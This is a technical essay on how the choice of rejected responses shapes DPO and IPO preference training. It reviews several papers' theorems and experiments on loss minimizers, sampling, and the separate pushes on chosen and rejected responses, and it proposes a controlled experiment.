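Another argument for the chosen response is that the DPO loss for a pair contains only the probabilities of its two responses. If an excellent answer never appears in the data, no term rewards the model for making it more likely. Lowering the probability of a bad answer doesn't determine which answer the model gives instead. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that one training step leaves the probability of a response outside the data unchanged. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result, but the two papers share two researchers, so they are not independent confirmation.

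The proof assumes that training can change each response's log-ratio independently. Even in this simple model, probabilities must add up to one, so if the chosen response gains more probability than the negative loses, the difference comes from responses outside the pair. The probabilities of those other responses fall, but the ratios between them stay fixed.

The assumption also fails for real language models, where all responses depend on the same parameters. A stored dataset usually holds a few texts per prompt, so nearly everything the model could write is outside the data. If the theorem held literally, DPO would hardly change how a model answers. Training works because changing the probability of one text also changes the probability of similar texts. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on a single pair, a text similar to the chosen response became noticeably more likely. When they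 took a training step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to such similarities. The argument is still reasonable for good answers that resemble none of the chosen responses.

Both papers prove that a response that does appear in the data becomes more probable if it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts. Before training, the model's implicit rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, so a good answer that is compared only with better ones and wins 30% of the time will become less likely. The same answer will become more likely if it is compared with weak responses and wins 95% of the time. So even under this theorem, the other response in the pair affects how strongly training promotes a good answer.

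### When the negative changes the solution

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also derives the model that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen response and the negative come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The paper argues that large changes in the negatives may have little effect on this solution, especially where chosen responses are rare. We can check this with the four responses from the first section. If the chosen response is the better of two samples, it is A 51% of the time, B 40%, C 9% and D 0.25%. The table gives the solution for three sources of negatives at $\beta=1$.

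| Source of negatives | Share of A, B, C, D among the negatives | Trained model's probabilities for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 30%, 40%, 25%, 5% | 51%, 40%, 9%, 0% |
| Mostly the worst response | 2%, 3%, 5%, 90% | 57%, 40%, 3%, 0% |
| B is rarely the negative | 30%, 5%, 40%, 25% | 14%, 85%, 1%, 0% |

Using mostly the worst response as the negative, instead of ordinary samples, makes little difference, because the good responses A and B become rarer among the negatives in about the same proportion. But when B is rarely the negative, it overtakes A, even though A is better and is the chosen response more often. The formula treats the distributions of chosen and negative responses symmetrically. The choice of negative is secondary only if it doesn't change the order of the good responses.

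The researchers also say that we can't reasonably expect DPO to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. At $\beta=1$, with negatives from the reference model, the solution equals the distribution of chosen responses (first row of the table). But their experiments used $\beta=0.1$, which raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the model would give A 99% of the probability even though A makes up only half of the chosen responses. The best chosen responses set the limit, and they can be much better than the average chosen response.

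### When sampling changes only the speed of training

If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and every response can appear in the data, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ is the only minimizer of the DPO loss, whatever the sampling distribution. Kim, Bai and colleagues show that other minimizers exist when some responses never appear. The loss then determines the ratios between the responses in the data but not how much probability goes to the rest.

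The analysis of training speed uses a simplified problem in which a response is a single number, its score falls with the squared distance from a target, and the model samples from a normal distribution. It compares ordinary pairs with pairs in which one response is the best of $K$ samples. When the model's average is three standard deviations from the target and $K$ is large, the best-of-$K$ pairs make the loss about five times as curved as ordinary pairs do, which generally speeds up training. Once the model is on target, they can halve the curvature. The analysis also derives a higher upper bound on the gradient for a model far from the target, but this doesn't prove that the gradient itself is larger.

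In this problem the second response is always an ordinary sample, so taking the best of $K$ also widens the score gap. The same is probably true of the paper's experiment with a language model. That experiment replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples, so the chosen responses became both better and on-policy. The trained model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs, and 58.6% after a second round with new samples.

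Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop the Bradley-Terry assumption. They study IPO, one of the DPO variants mentioned earlier, for one prompt with a finite list of possible responses. Both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution $\mu$, which gives every response some probability. With $\beta$ again as the weight of the KL penalty, the solution is

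$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

where $w(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. For any fixed $\mu$, they can construct preferences under which the response that beats every other one does not gain the most. Choosing $\mu$ to suit the preferences always corrects this.

If preferences are consistent in the way Bradley-Terry implies, IPO ranks the responses correctly for every $\mu$, but $\mu$ still affects how far apart they are. Under certain conditions, such as a few good responses far above a long tail of bad ones, sampling good responses more often separates them further from each other. In the example with four responses, A wins 74% of its comparisons under ordinary sampling and B wins 58%. If D makes up 90% of the samples, with A, B and C at 2%, 3% and 5%, A wins 98.1% and B wins 96.9%. The difference between them falls from about 16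 percentage points to 1.2 because both nearly always beat D. Comparisons with very bad responses therefore reveal little about which good response is better. But $\mu$ supplies the chosen responses as well as the negatives, so the theorem can't show which side of the pair matters more.

On-policy sampling can cause problems when each round's model generates the next round's data. Chen, He and colleagues prove that consistent preferences can then concentrate the model on a single response. If the preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model can oscillate. More on-policy data, a weaker KL penalty and frequent updates to the reference model make these problems worse. In their experiments, they apply the formula repeatedly to four-response examples built from human ratings, without training a language model. They report similar results for DPO.

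### Removing one of the two pushes

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2026), a revision of a December 2025 study, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the negative's contribution by removing its part of the update. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback. At several stages, they compared the gradients for raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the negative's with the direction that would make the fully trained model's answers more likely.

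On new prompts from UltraFeedback, most of the change in the model's answers came from the push on the chosen responses. On prompts from a different dataset, this push moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the push on the negatives moved it away from them. Later in training, the two effects reversed. The same reversal occurred when Qwen generated new pairs throughout training.

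To test whether the early push on the negatives helps, Wang and colleagues removed it and trained on the chosen responses alone for up to 3,000 steps with Pythia and 120 with Qwen. In a separate test, they removed the push on the chosen responses late in training, from step 6,000 with Pythia and step 180 with Qwen. Both changes lowered the AlpacaEval win rate. The researchers infer that each push usefully restrains the other, even when it leads away from the final answers.

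This is good evidence that negatives contribute something, but Wang and colleagues did not rescale the remaining push, so the size of the updates changed too. Removing the push on the negative also left some of its influence in place, because the negative's implicit reward still affects the weight on the chosen response. The tests compare a push with no push, so they don't show whether one negative is better than another.

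Wang and colleagues then shifted the emphasis gradually from the chosen responses to the negatives. Several such schedules gave Qwen win rates of 83.6% to 87.9%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary DPO, and Llama-3-8B win rates of 69.5% to 77.5%, compared with 67.1%. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may explain part of the gain. The schedules can end with training on negatives alone, which seems to conflict with the finding that removing the chosen responses late in training does harm. But Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on held-out prompts, so the reported models may have had little training on negatives alone.

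### Whether likely, clearly worse negatives still matter

The experiments with five quality levels covered a limited range of negatives. With the best response as the chosen one, even the narrowest average gap on UltraFeedback was 2.3. If one point of the reward model's score equals one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula, a label is right 91% of the time at that gap, and the factor $\tanh(\Delta/2)$ from the first section rises only from 0.82 to almost 1 as the gap grows to 7.6. We should therefore expect the choice of negative to have only a small effect once the negative is clearly worse. The range also left out the extreme failures found in large pools, where using the worst of 200 samples lowered the performance of Llama's chat version by more than five points.

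The researchers did not report how likely the negatives were under the model being trained. Most of the responses came from existing datasets and other models, and two negatives with the same score could differ greatly in likelihood. These runs therefore can't test the squeezing effect.

In another experiment in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the researchers replaced 10% of the pairs with pairs containing one of the model's own responses. With the best chosen responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger change than any caused by the negative's score. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and took the one with the highest score. According to their algorithm, this response became the negative if it scored below the original chosen response. Otherwise it became the chosen response, and the original chosen response became the negative. But in a note to their data, they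 say the chosen responses stayed the same, so the source of the gain is uncertain.

If better chosen responses had produced the gain, the runs with weaker chosen responses should have gained more, since the model's samples could more easily beat the existing ones. These runs reached only 27.7%, compared with 26.7% for what appears to be the same data without on-policy responses. (The researchers compare 27.7% with 25.8%, which matches a run with lower-quality chosen responses.) This suggests that likely negatives helped when the chosen responses were good, but the evidence is weak. The added negatives were also the best of eight, so the experiment did not test likely responses that were clearly worse.

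### A comparison that would separate the factors

A better test would vary the quality of the chosen response, the score gap and the negative's likelihood in one experiment. For each prompt, we could sample 200 responses from the model in training and add responses from other models to include more texts that the model is unlikely to produce. One set of chosen responses would score at the average of the model's samples, and another would score two standard deviations above it. We would pair each chosen response with negatives that score one and two standard deviations below that response. For each gap, we would choose one negative with a high log-likelihood per token and one with a low one, matched for score and length.

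That makes eight datasets with the same prompts and the same number of pairs. Two more runs would train the model only to imitate the chosen responses, one for each level of quality. The quality of the chosen response and the score gap determine the negative's score, so the design can't vary that score independently. But within each combination of quality and gap, only the negative's likelihood would differ systematically.

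If likely and unlikely negatives gave the same results, and neither did much better than imitation, the choice of negative would be secondary. If likely negatives did better mainly at the wider gap, that would support choosing negatives that are both likely and clearly worse. Each dataset would need several runs and more questions than AlpacaEval's 805. With only 805, a raw win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the differences of 0.8 and 1.4 points between negatives when the chosen responses were identical.
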